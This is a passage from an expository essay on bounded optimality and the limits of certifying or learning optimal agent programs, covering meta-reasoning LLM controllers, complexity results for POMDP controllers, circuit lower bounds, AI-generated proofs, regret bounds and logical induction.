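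*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) does count the computation used for control. Its Meta-Reasoning Agent manages many calls to a language model on a long task, and every call its controller makes leaves fewer for the work itself. In each round, the controller assesses what the previous work has established, proposes next steps, judges which proposal is worth the computation it needs, and assigns the work. It makes this judgement qualitatively, without calculating a number for the value of a computation.

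The researchers compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with a simpler agent that had the same models, workers and allowance but chose each step in a single call. The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, by about four points on average. The largest gain on a programming benchmark came with GPT-5.5, which went from 63.7% to 71.5%. With 400 calls instead of 1,200, however, Opus 4.8 did worse under the Meta-Reasoning Agent, scoring 56.6% against 62.7% under the simpler agent. It also did worse on chess problems, where further checking sometimes led it to abandon a correct answer.

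Part of the Meta-Reasoning Agent's advantage came from continuing to work. On the programming benchmark, both agents were allowed 1,200 calls. The simpler agent with GPT-5.5 used only about 18% of them, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all. Because of this difference, the experiment doesn't show that the controller gets more from each call.

### What guarantees do such controllers carry?

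A limit on computation is the easiest thing to guarantee, because ordinary code can count calls and stop before starting another. But Dahal and colleagues enforce their limit only between rounds, so workers already running finish their jobs and can take the total slightly over it. To make the limit strict, the code would have to reserve enough calls for the longest possible job before starting any job.

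Guarantees about quality are harder to get. The theorems about metalevel decision processes require correct probabilities for the results of each computation, and nobody has these for a language model's next thousand tokens. Controllers for language models are therefore justified by their average test scores.

Test scores can support a guarantee if there are enough of them. Suppose a designer fixes 100 candidate controllers in advance and scores each from 0 to 1 on the same problems, with the score accounting for the computation the controller itself uses. About 61,000 problems are enough to estimate all 100 average scores to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, by the same statistical bound that required about 38,000 letters for one of the mail sorter's networks. The candidate with the highest test score is then within 0.02 of the best of the 100, and so at most 0.02 worse than the equal split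 if that is one of the candidates. The benchmarks for the Meta-Reasoning Agent contain between 30 and 507 problems, far too few for such a margin. The bound also holds only for new problems drawn from the same source as the tests, and it doesn't compare the winner with any controller outside the 100.

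## How hard is it to find or certify the best program?

Tests can identify the best of 100 controllers, but bounded optimality is a claim about every program the machine can run. To establish it, a designer has to find a program, check its score, and certify that no other program on the machine scores higher. Das remarks that bounded optimality shifts the burden of rationality to the designer without removing it. Checking the score is often easy, finding the program is usually hard, and in most cases no one knows how to certify that it is the best.

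### Why undecidability isn't the obstacle

Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given nontrivial property. This might seem to make all three tasks impossible.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study a closely related case, in which an AI system proposes changes to its own code and an automatic gate accepts or rejects each one. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. Someone can then write a candidate that runs the gate on the candidate's own code and outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate is wrong either way, because it accepts a candidate that scores 0 or rejects one that scores 1. So no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Making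 the gate random doesn't help, and hiding its code only makes such a candidate harder to find.

This construction needs unlimited running time. If the score counts only what a program outputs within T steps, the gate can run each candidate for T steps and score its output. This takes the gate more than T steps, so a candidate that tries to run the gate runs out of time and scores 0. Moser and colleagues prove that exhaustive testing then finds an improvement whenever a finite list of proposals contains one. They extend the result to agents that interact with an environment, provided that the agent's lifetime, its computation per step and its sets of actions and observations are all finite, and the probabilities and rewards are computable fractions.

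A finite machine with a finite lifetime in such an environment meets these conditions, so trying every program would in principle complete all three tasks, but the computation required is an obstacle. If an agent can receive ten observations at each of 30 steps, even a single program may have 10^30 possible histories.

### Checking a score

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are in NP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, perhaps in exponential time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these, and most researchers expect them to be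 harder than NP-complete ones.

How hard it is to check a program's score depends on how the program is written. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, note that a controller with a fixed set of internal states is easy to score by solving a system of linear equations. With 20 internal states and 1,000 environment states, there are 20,000 equations. But a short program can respond differently to every history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with time. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that computing the exact expected reward of a small policy over a finite number of steps is complete for the class PP, which lies between NP and PSPACE. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of an exponentially long list of cases have some property.

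An approximate answer takes much less computation. As with the mail sorter's networks, about 38,000 simulated runs are enough to reliably estimate an average score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01, no matter how many histories there are.

Sampling can't establish that a program behaves well on *every* input, since the tests may miss a rare input that causes a failure. Establishing this for a neural network can mean checking whether any input in a given range produces an output in a forbidden range. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this check is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network can compute a logical formula, so a general method for the check could also decide whether any assignment of true and false makes a formula true.

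Comparing a program with the best alternative in each of many possible environments is also hard. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an actuator that slips by an unknown amount p between 0 and 1. A controller with setting c succeeds with probability 1 − (p − c)², and the designer may choose c in steps of one eighth. The single setting 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. If the controller can choose the best of 0, 1/2 and 1 after learning about p, the worst-case regret falls to 1/16. The calculation is easy for one number p, but with many uncertain probabilities, confirming that a given policy stays within a regret limit is at least as hard as confirming that a logical formula has no solution.

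### Finding the best program

The difficulty of planning depends heavily on how much of the environment's state the agent can see. If the agent always sees the full state, methods such as dynamic programming find an optimal policy in polynomial time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the agent sees only part of the state. They also showed that, most likely, no program with polynomial time and memory can carry out an optimal policy for such problems, even if the designer had unlimited time to prepare it. If so, a best program for the machine would still exist, but it could not implement the perfectly rational agent function.

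Limiting the agent's size can itself make the design problem hard. According to Vlassis and colleagues, finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is NP-hard even when the agent sees the full state.

They prove a similar result for a very simple controller, which is blind (it receives no observations), has no memory, and picks every action at random from the same probability distribution. They show that finding the best distribution is hard by translating another problem into it. In that problem, some pairs of points are joined by lines, and the task is to find the largest group of points with no two joined. This is NP-complete even when every point has exactly three neighbours.

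The translation gives the environment one state and the controller one action for each point. Picking a point moves the controller there. The controller receives a penalty of 1 whenever it picks its current point or one of that point's neighbours. It starts at a random point, so its expected penalty on the first step is 4/n whatever it picks, where n is the number of points. On each later step, its current point is its previous pick, so the expected penalty is the probability that two independent picks coincide or are neighbours.

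If the controller picks evenly among k points with no two joined, two picks coincide with probability 1/k and are never joined, so the expected loss is 1/k per step. A larger group of such points gives a smaller loss, and no distribution does better than an even split over the largest group. To see why, suppose the controller gives positive probability to two joined points, u and v. Two picks from this pair always give a loss of 1, so moving probability from u to v changes the expected loss at a constant rate. At least one of the two points can therefore take all of the pair's probability without raising the expected loss. The designer can repeat this until no two of the remaining points are joined, and an even split over those points then minimises the expected loss.

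The lowest possible penalty per step is 1 divided by the size of the largest group. A fast method for finding the best blind controller could therefore be used to compute that size, and so to solve every problem in NP quickly.

The corners and edges of a cube form a small example graph in which each corner has three neighbours. A controller that picks evenly among four corners, no two of which share an edge, has a loss of 1/4 per step. Picking evenly among all eight gives a loss of 1/2, and always picking the same corner gives a loss of 1. Without randomness, the designer could find the best controller by trying each of the eight actions. Randomness makes a much better controller possible, but on large graphs the best one is much harder to find.

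Deciding how an agent should spend its computing time is no easier. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) describes a newspaper company that runs an anytime algorithm overnight to improve the routes of its three truck fleets. The best five-hour plan spends three hours on the first fleet and two on the second, saving 2.5 units. The best six-hour plan spends all six hours on the third fleet, saving 4. The company therefore can't build a good long plan by extending a good short one. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this allocation problem is NP-complete even if the company knows exactly what every hour of computing will save.

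Dividing planning time among fleets becomes easy if each extra hour spent on a fleet saves no more than the one before, but many algorithms violate this condition because they have a setup phase in which nothing improves. Conitzer and Sandholm also show that choosing which options to examine is NP-hard, even if each option takes only one test, and that choosing a series of questions to identify the agent's situation is PSPACE-hard. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that one class of metareasoning problems can be solved in polynomial time, but concludes that optimal metareasoning is still impractical because of the extra work it adds.

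These theorems concern the worst case over all problems of a given kind. The mail sorter avoids that worst case because its programs are simple lists. The search for the best small decision tree also succeeds on some large problems.

### Certifying that no program is better

Checking the four corners is enough to confirm that a blind controller can achieve a loss as low as 1/4 on the cube. Proving that none can do better requires ruling out every group of five corners with no two joined by an edge. The proof is short for the cube because its eight corners form four pairs along parallel edges. A group with no joined corners contains at most one corner from each pair, so it has at most four corners.

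Pairing neighbouring points does not always give the exact maximum. In the Petersen graph, which has ten points with three neighbours each, it shows only that a group with no two neighbours has at most five points, while the largest has four. If every true upper bound of this kind had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two are equal.

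A designer can therefore have the best program, know its exact score, and still be unable to show that it is the best. A long record of failed attempts to beat a program doesn't prove that nothing can. For decades, the fastest known deterministic algorithm for finding the set of links that connects a network with the lowest total weight took very slightly more than linear time. In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song posted one that takes linear time. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that AI generated its main ideas entirely. The new algorithm is easy to certify as optimal to within a constant factor, because any algorithm for this problem has to read the weight of every link.

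Few tasks have a simple argument showing that a program is the best one for its machine. Suppose an agent receives logical formulas and earns a point each time it correctly reports, before a deadline, whether a formula has a solution. To certify that no program on the agent's machine can get more than 90% right, the designer has to rule out every program that fits on the machine and meets the deadline. Such a program could store a list of logic gates, called a Boolean circuit, and use a short routine to evaluate it. The certificate would therefore have to show that no circuit small enough to store and evaluate in time gets more than 90% right, a result that complexity theorists call a circuit lower bound.

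Researchers have rarely been able to prove strong lower bounds on the computation a task requires. A counting argument shows that most functions need enormous circuits, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But it doesn't identify which functions, and a designer needs a bound for one particular task. In 2022, Li and Yang set a record for general circuits by proving that a particular function needs about 3.1 gates per input bit.

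In the 1990s Razborov and Rudich found a reason why strong lower bounds for general circuits are hard to prove, called the natural-proofs barrier. Many lower-bound proofs identify a property that no function with a small circuit has. They call such a proof natural if a fair share of all functions have the property and a computer can test for it efficiently from the function's complete table of outputs. This test would distinguish random functions from the pseudorandom ones used in cryptography, which have small circuits but are supposed to look random. If those functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, the test can't exist, and no natural proof can give a strong lower bound for general circuits.

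### What changed in late 2026

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a lower bound that theorists had sought since 1979. It implies that a circuit that only adds and multiplies needs more than any polynomial number of steps to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of the same table is ad − bc, and determinants are easy to compute even for large tables.

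Aaronson notes that both proofs end with diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list, and that this should let them avoid the natural-proofs barrier. The proofs show that strong lower bounds are possible for at least one broad kind of circuit. But programs on ordinary computers manipulate bits, which may give them more power than addition and multiplication alone. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the theorem implies no comparable bound for Boolean circuits.

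A month earlier, both companies had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. This was the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that a simpler refutation followed within a month. Researchers had derived many lower bounds from the hypothesis, so any claim of near-optimality that depended on one of them lost its support.

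OpenAI's algorithm does not give any real machine a better program, though. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer's memory. A result about how the number of steps grows with input size can be true and important without affecting which program is best for a particular machine. The bound for the permanent has the same limitation, because it contains an unspecified constant and so gives no number of steps for a table of a given size.

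Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, when Fortnow wrote *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) for Computational Complexity. He believes P and NP differ but doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson puts the probability that they differ at 96% and thinks a proof could come at any time.

A proof that P and NP differ wouldn't certify any agent program. It would show that no polynomial-time algorithm solves *every* instance of an NP-complete problem, but Fortnow points out that programs might still handle the instances people care about well. If P equaled NP and someone found a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems, designers could quickly find the best small deterministic controller and certify it, because its score is easy to check.

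### Asking for less

Restricting the programs considered can make the problem easy. Vlassis and colleagues identify a special case of the blind-controller problem in which repeating some single action forever is always optimal, so the designer only has to try each action once. But the restriction has to be well chosen. *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (2013) proves that finding the best controller of a given size is still NP-hard when the designer can impose arbitrary constraints on its structure. A proof that a program is the best in a restricted class also doesn't cover any program outside that class.

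Even an approximately optimal program can be hard to find. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several kinds of partially observed problem, no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor of the best.

Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, finds a sharp threshold for single decisions. An agent knows the process that generated an observation and has to choose an action. Suppose one action always earns at least 60% of what the best action would, and no other action has a higher minimum. The agent can guarantee 60% by always taking that action, whatever it observes. Liu proves that unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee 61% after every observation, for every process that might generate it. But if the agent only has to do well on average and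 the number of possible observations is limited, simulation gets as close to the optimum as desired, with high confidence.

A designer can also certify that a program is within some gap of the best one, without finding the best one. For a partially observed problem, the designer can compute in polynomial time how well an agent would do if it saw everything and computed instantly. No program on any machine can beat that score. If it is 100 and the designer's program scores 93, the program is at most 7 points below the best for its machine. This bound may be loose, because part of the gap comes from information that no program could have had. The bound is tight for the robot in the slippery maze, because the best small tree takes only half a step longer on average than the best policy of any size.

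Another approach is to require proof that each new program improves on the old one, as the Gödel machine does. Moser and colleagues point out that this requirement rules out every bad change but, when running time is unlimited, also rules out infinitely many good ones.

Limiting the test time makes exhaustive testing possible, but the limit can distort the result. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that shows how. With ten tasks, the first program solves all of them, but too slowly to score any points. Each update makes the program solve one task within the time limit and stop solving another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can eventually solve has fallen from 10 to 5. If the time limit is the agent's real deadline, the updates do no harm, because the slow answers were worthless. They do harm if the tests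 are stricter than the real deadline, and Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the tests with more time.

### Proofs that AI writes

AI has also made formal proofs take much less work to produce. According to Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP came with about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Anthropic's model Claude found the result and wrote both the paper and the formal proof. A designer could use such a system to prove that a program meets a deadline or reaches a stated score, a task that once might have taken specialists years.

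Someone still has to check that the theorem is the intended one. Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement about 3-SAT with the result in its paper, and found that the formal statement was correct but gave a weaker bound. For an agent program, the formal statement has to describe the machine, the environments and the utility function, and Lean can't check whether that description is accurate.

Making proofs easier to produce helps only where a proof of manageable length exists. The proof that no 3-bit controller can track the hidden object more than half the time at certain steps is a few lines long, because it relies on a simple count of memory states. AI may find similar arguments that people have missed for other tasks. For the 8-megabyte chess computer, nobody knows whether any proof identifying the best program is short enough to write down.

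## Can a learner match every efficient policy?

A designer who can't find the best program for a machine can build one that learns, and try to prove that it ends up doing nearly as well as every policy in a large comparison class. A natural class is all policies that a computer can run in polynomial time. The designer doesn't have to know which is best. *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives* (Orton, 2023) gives the example of a game in which players factor large integers. Nobody knows how well the best efficient factoring program does, but a regret bound doesn't require knowing this, because it shows only that the learner does about as well as that program.

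### Hedge with 10^30 advisers

Suppose a learner chooses an action in each of a million rounds and incurs a loss between 0 and 1 each time. Its comparison class is the roughly 10^30 programs of 100 bits, each of which recommends an action in every round. The Hedge algorithm first gives every program a weight of 1. In each round it picks a program at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows the recommendation. It then multiplies every program's weight by e^(−η · loss), where loss is the loss that program's recommendation would have caused in that round and η is the learning rate. With η = 0.0235, a program whose total loss is 100 higher than another's has about a tenth of the other's weight.

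The regret bound follows from tracking the total weight. Let N be the number of programs, T the number of rounds, L the learner's expected total loss and L* the total loss of the best program. The total weight starts at N. By a standard inequality, a round in which the learner's expected loss is x multiplies the total by at most e^(−ηx + η²/8). At the end, the total is at least the weight of the best program, so

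e^(−ηL*) ≤ N · e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms gives

L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The best choice of η makes the two terms equal, and the bound becomes √((T/2) · ln N). For 2^100 programs and a million rounds, this is about 5,900, or 0.6% a round. The bound holds for every sequence of losses, so the designer doesn't need the probabilities p(E) that the definition of bounded optimality requires.

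The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of programs, so allowing programs of 200 bits raises it only to about 8,300. But Hedge runs every program in every round, so allowing the longer programs raises the number of runs per round from about 10^30 to 10^60. A million rounds supply enough information to choose well among all these programs, but no computer could run them all.

Hedge is practical when the class is small. If a system uses it to choose among 100 controllers over 61,000 problems, its average loss is at most about 0.006 above that of the best controller. Unlike a guarantee based on prior tests, this one doesn't assume that new problems resemble old ones. However, the system has to run all 100 controllers on every problem.

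### Betting on unproved mathematics

A learner can compete with infinitely many programs if it considers them gradually. The best-known example concerns beliefs about mathematics, such as Savage's bet on a distant digit of π. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we can't expect estimates made with limited computing to obey the laws of probability, because obeying them takes computation.

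*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 10% is a price of 10 cents. The rivals are traders, polynomial-time programs that decide each day what to buy and sell. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. For example, if the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy a share every day and gain 50 cents on each. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

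To build one, Garrabrant and colleagues combine the trades of a growing list of traders, capping each trader's losses and giving less weight to those further down the list. On day n, their algorithm searches for prices at which the combined trade gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true, so the total gains never reach a dollar. If any trader could exploit the market, the combination would too, so none can. Such prices always exist because the traders have to respond continuously to price changes. Otherwise, a statement that was true exactly when its own price was below 50 cents might have no stable price.

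A logical inductor learns to assign about 10% probability to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided the digits are hard to predict. It also learns to assign high probability to theorems that an efficient program can list, often long before it has proofs of them.

However, Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing what to reason about, and its guarantees concern the long run. They also prove that no computable formula can predict how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of a given theorem. With such a formula, one could determine whether any statement is provable. One would search for a proof while watching the statement's price, and a price still low after the predicted time would show that no proof exists. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can decide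 this for all statements.

### Agents that test promises

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't act on them. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies a similar idea to decisions. For each of a series of choices, its agent picks an option and estimates the reward, which is between 0 and 1. The agent competes with programs, called hypotheses, that recommend an option and promise a reward. One comparison class the paper mentions is all 8-megabyte programs, the same size as the chess programs that Russell and Subramanian considered.

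A boundedly rational inductive agent satisfies two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing the hypothesis by following its recommendations. The agent may keep rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

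Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to a remote binary digit of π. The hypothesis "take the 0.6 and expect 0.6" is always right, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. Since it can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn at least 0.6 on average. If it can't predict the digits, choosing them earns only 0.5 on average, so it has to take the 0.6 almost every time.

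Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder picks the option, pays its bid and collects the reward, so hypotheses that overestimate the reward lose their wealth. Each hypothesis also receives small allowances whose total grows without limit, so the agent eventually tests it again.

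This can take an extremely long time. In the paper's example of a suitable allowance, hypothesis i receives 1/(n · i²) in round n. Suppose the first hypothesis bids and earns 0.5 in every round, while the tenth would earn 1 if it won. The tenth has to save more than 0.5 from its allowance before it can win an auction, which takes over 10^21 rounds. A designer could choose a more generous allowance, but the definition sets no deadline.

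The agent also needs more computing time than the hypotheses, though the extra factor can grow as slowly as the designer likes. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' time limit, some hypothesis could run the agent's own program, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis, which violates the second condition.

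When two of these agents play each other, they may learn to cooperate. Suppose a Prisoner's Dilemma pays each player 0.75 if both cooperate and 0.25 if both betray, while a lone betrayer gets 1 and the victim gets 0. Either player can guarantee itself 0.25 by betraying. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem": play can settle arbitrarily close to any mix of outcomes that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself. Steady cooperation is one such mix. In their construction, each agent tests betrayal only in rounds when the other also betrays, so testing a hypothesis that predicts 0.9 for betrayal yields 0.25, which is evidence against the hypothesis. But the theorem also allows a mix of 90% mutual betrayal and 10% mutual cooperation, which pays each player only 0.30.

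### Predicting what an efficient program generates

Some results give an explicit number of rounds. In *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) study a learner that predicts the next symbol of a sequence. An unknown randomized program of s bits generates the sequence in at most t steps. Like AIXI, the learner favours short explanations. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and the time-bounded version counts only programs that finish within a given time.

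Hirahara and Nanashima assume that an efficient algorithm can estimate time-bounded complexity, with an answer that lies between the unbounded and the time-bounded value, apart from a small error. Under this assumption, they prove that a single learner can predict every such sequence. Let ε be the permitted error in the predicted probabilities and δ the share of rounds in which the learner may exceed it. For s = 100 and ε = δ = 0.1, one version needs on the order of s/(ε²δ) = 100,000 rounds, but its running time is t raised to a power proportional to 1/δ. A polynomial-time version needs on the order of s/(ε⁶δ⁵) = 10^13 rounds for one-bit symbols, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even with unlimited computation, a learner would need on the order of 11,000 rounds. These figures all omit unknown constants.

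They also construct a family of polynomial-time learners with a guarantee that needs no unproved assumption. If any efficient algorithm can predict the next bit of a given kind of sequence to any fixed accuracy, some learner in the family can too. They warn that a large hidden constant may make these learners too slow to use.

Predicting a label can be easier than predicting the data. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a new data point each round and predicts its yes-or-no label, which a fixed but unknown rule determines. The data points, like daily weather records, may depend on one another, and they may do so in any way, provided that some program could generate them in a given polynomial time. A single learner handles all such processes, and the share of rounds it gets wrong approaches zero if the rule belongs to a sufficiently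 simple class.

The learner first draws samples from a universal simulator, which imitates every efficient process to some degree. Many rules label these samples identically. For example, if the samples are points on a line and each rule labels a point "yes" when it lies above some threshold, the rules can label 1,000 points in only 1,001 ways. The learner keeps one candidate rule for each pattern of labels and runs a version of Hedge on the candidates, so it doesn't have to consider every rule in the class.

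This guarantee may also take a very long time to become useful. The largest term in the regret bound is on the order of D · T / log₂(1 + N/T), where T is the number of rounds, N is the number of samples, and D measures how far the simulator is from the true process. If D is 20, this term is still about a million for a million rounds and a trillion samples, which is no better than being wrong in every round. Voitovych and colleagues prove that for some pairs of process and simulator, no learner with the same number of samples can do much better.

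### Secret keys

Cryptography explains why these guarantees rely on strong assumptions or very long waits. A pseudorandom generator expands a short secret key into a long sequence that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. Suppose the learner has to predict such a sequence, generated from a 128-bit key. An efficient program with the key built in predicts every bit correctly, but an efficient learner without the key gets about half the bits wrong, so its regret after a million rounds is about 500,000.

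The learner has enough information to learn to predict the bits. If it could predict each bit by a majority vote over all 2^128 keys and drop those that were wrong, it would make at most 128 mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining keys. But it can't test that many keys. So if secure generators exist, no efficient learner can match every efficient policy in a realistic number of rounds. The theorem about inductive agents still holds, because in the limit the agent has time to test every key.

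The assumption behind Hirahara and Nanashima's universal learner would remove this obstacle, because it implies that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, do not exist. Much of cryptography depends on these functions, so cryptographers expect the assumption to be false.

One-way functions also limit the label-predicting learner. Voitovych and colleagues show that it does much better if it can use the simulator to generate possible continuations of a given history. Its regret then grows as √(dT(1 + D)), where d measures the complexity of the class of rules and is 1 for thresholds. For thresholds with D = 20 and a million rounds, this is about 4,600, up to a constant factor. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can produce such continuations from the universal simulator. They also show how to produce continuations efficiently for some processes with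 a known structure, such as linear dynamical systems.

### When actions change later rounds

Regret can be misleading when the learner's actions affect what happens next. In each round, the usual definition compares the learner's loss with the loss another action would have incurred *after the same history*. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that an algorithm can keep its regret low by making the alternatives worse. Suppose one action causes every action to lose 1 in the next round. A learner that always takes it loses 1 in every round after the first but has almost no regret, because any other action would also have lost 1 in those rounds.

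The environment may also respond to a prediction of what the agent will do. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, an agent chooses action A with probability p. Action A pays 0.25 + p/2, and action B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always chooses A earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always chooses B has no regret but earns only 0.25, the lowest expected reward possible in this example.

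Arora and colleagues propose measuring *policy regret*, which is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the other policy from the start and the environment had reacted to that policy instead. In the example with A and B, always choosing B has a policy regret of 0.5 per round.

No learner can keep policy regret low in every environment. If a learner's first choice is some action with probability p, an environment could respond to that choice with a loss of 1 in every later round. Over T rounds, the expected policy regret is then about pT, although the ordinary regret is zero. Environments with such traps need a different type of guarantee.

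A learner can still bound its policy regret if losses depend only on the current action and the previous m. It repeats each action for a whole batch of rounds and updates once per batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, its losses are the same as if it had always taken that action. Suppose an algorithm has an ordinary regret bound of √T, which is 1,000 over a million rounds. With m = 1 and batches of 100, the bound on policy regret is about 20,000, so the bound per round rises from 0.001 to 0.02.

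*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) proves that policy regret can grow as slowly as √T, up to logarithmic factors, even when the learner sees only part of the situation and faces an adaptive opponent. The theorem assumes that the opponent's behaviour depends only on the learner's last few policies and changes smoothly with them, and that the learner's observations reveal enough about the hidden state. It bounds lost reward but not the time needed to compute the learner's policies.

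Computation is a separate obstacle in these settings. A policy for a three-step task with 100 states and two actions specifies an action for each state at each step, so there are 2^300 policies. If rewards for the whole task range from 0 to 1 and the learner can see what every policy would have earned, Hedge's regret after a million attempts is at most about 0.01 per attempt. But Hedge would have to keep track of every policy, and there may be no efficient alternative. *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games* (Brown, 2022) proves that when an adversary can change both the rewards and the effects of actions between attempts, achieving an average regret that falls to zero is NP-hard even for three-step tasks.

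*Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2018) finds similar limits for a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. A violation may do more damage if others have occurred recently, so the payoffs depend on the last few outcomes. If the hospital sees only the outcome of each round and not what the employees did, no efficient algorithm can drive its average regret to zero unless fast randomized algorithms exist for every problem in NP. This is true even if the employees ignore the audits, though an efficient algorithm exists for such employees if the hospital accepts some fixed amount of average regret. If the employees can adapt to the whole history of audits, no algorithm, however slow, can guarantee that average regret goes to zero.

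### How this differs from bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian compare programs that run on the same machine, whereas a regret bound usually allows the learner more computation than the programs it is compared with. A machine that performs a billion steps per round can run Hedge on 1,000 programs if each takes slightly under a million steps. After a million rounds, its average loss will be within 0.002 of the best program's. But a bounded-optimal program might use the whole billion steps for one better method. The bound doesn't compare the learner with that program, and the machine can't add it to the class without dropping all the others. Orton studies a related trade-off, in which the learner can run only a limited number of solvers on each problem and a higher limit gives a stronger regret guarantee.

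These theorems also generally treat time as a series of rounds, where the next round starts only after the learner has answered. A logical inductor could take a century to set one day's prices and still satisfy its criterion, but under bounded optimality the delay would lower the program's score. For a regret bound to apply to a real machine, the designer also has to show that the learner finishes every round on time.

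Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their agents only have to behave reasonably in the limit, which makes them easier to design than bounded-optimal ones. Their theorem also specifies running time only up to a constant factor, so an agent that takes 1,000 times as long per round still satisfies it. In a braking controller, that factor would turn a 10-millisecond delay into a 10-second one.

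## Which learning guarantees survive when the world is larger than the agent?

The Hedge algorithm can compete with 10^30 programs because it learns after every round what each of them would have lost. An agent in the physical world sees only the results of its own actions and has to use a model to predict what its other options would have led to. That model has to fit inside the agent's machine, which is a small part of the world the model describes.

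In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher at the Technion in Haifa, describes what fails when the world is larger than the agent. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy says this work aims for a theory that could be used to prove that methods for aligning AI systems succeed under stated assumptions.

The first difficulty is computation. A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a weight for each hypothesis, and updates the weights as observations arrive. Good planning is feasible for some priors, such as those limited to environments with few states. But 20 objects with ten possible positions each have 10^20 joint states, and general planning methods take longer as the number of states grows. Even if the hypotheses are limited to fast programs, the agent is usually still far too slow, partly because of the secret keys that defeat efficient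 learners.

### Traps and passwords

Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, and the choice is final. In environment 1, button A gives a reward of −1 in every later round and button B gives +1. In environment 2, the rewards are swapped. If the agent presses A with probability p, it loses an average of 2p per round relative to the best policy in environment 1, and 2(1 − p) in environment 2. These losses add up to 2, so the agent loses an average of at least 1 per round in at least one environment, however long it runs and however fast its machine is. A Bayesian agent that gives environment 2 a prior of 99% presses A and expects 0.98 per round, but it gets −1 per round if it is in environment 1.

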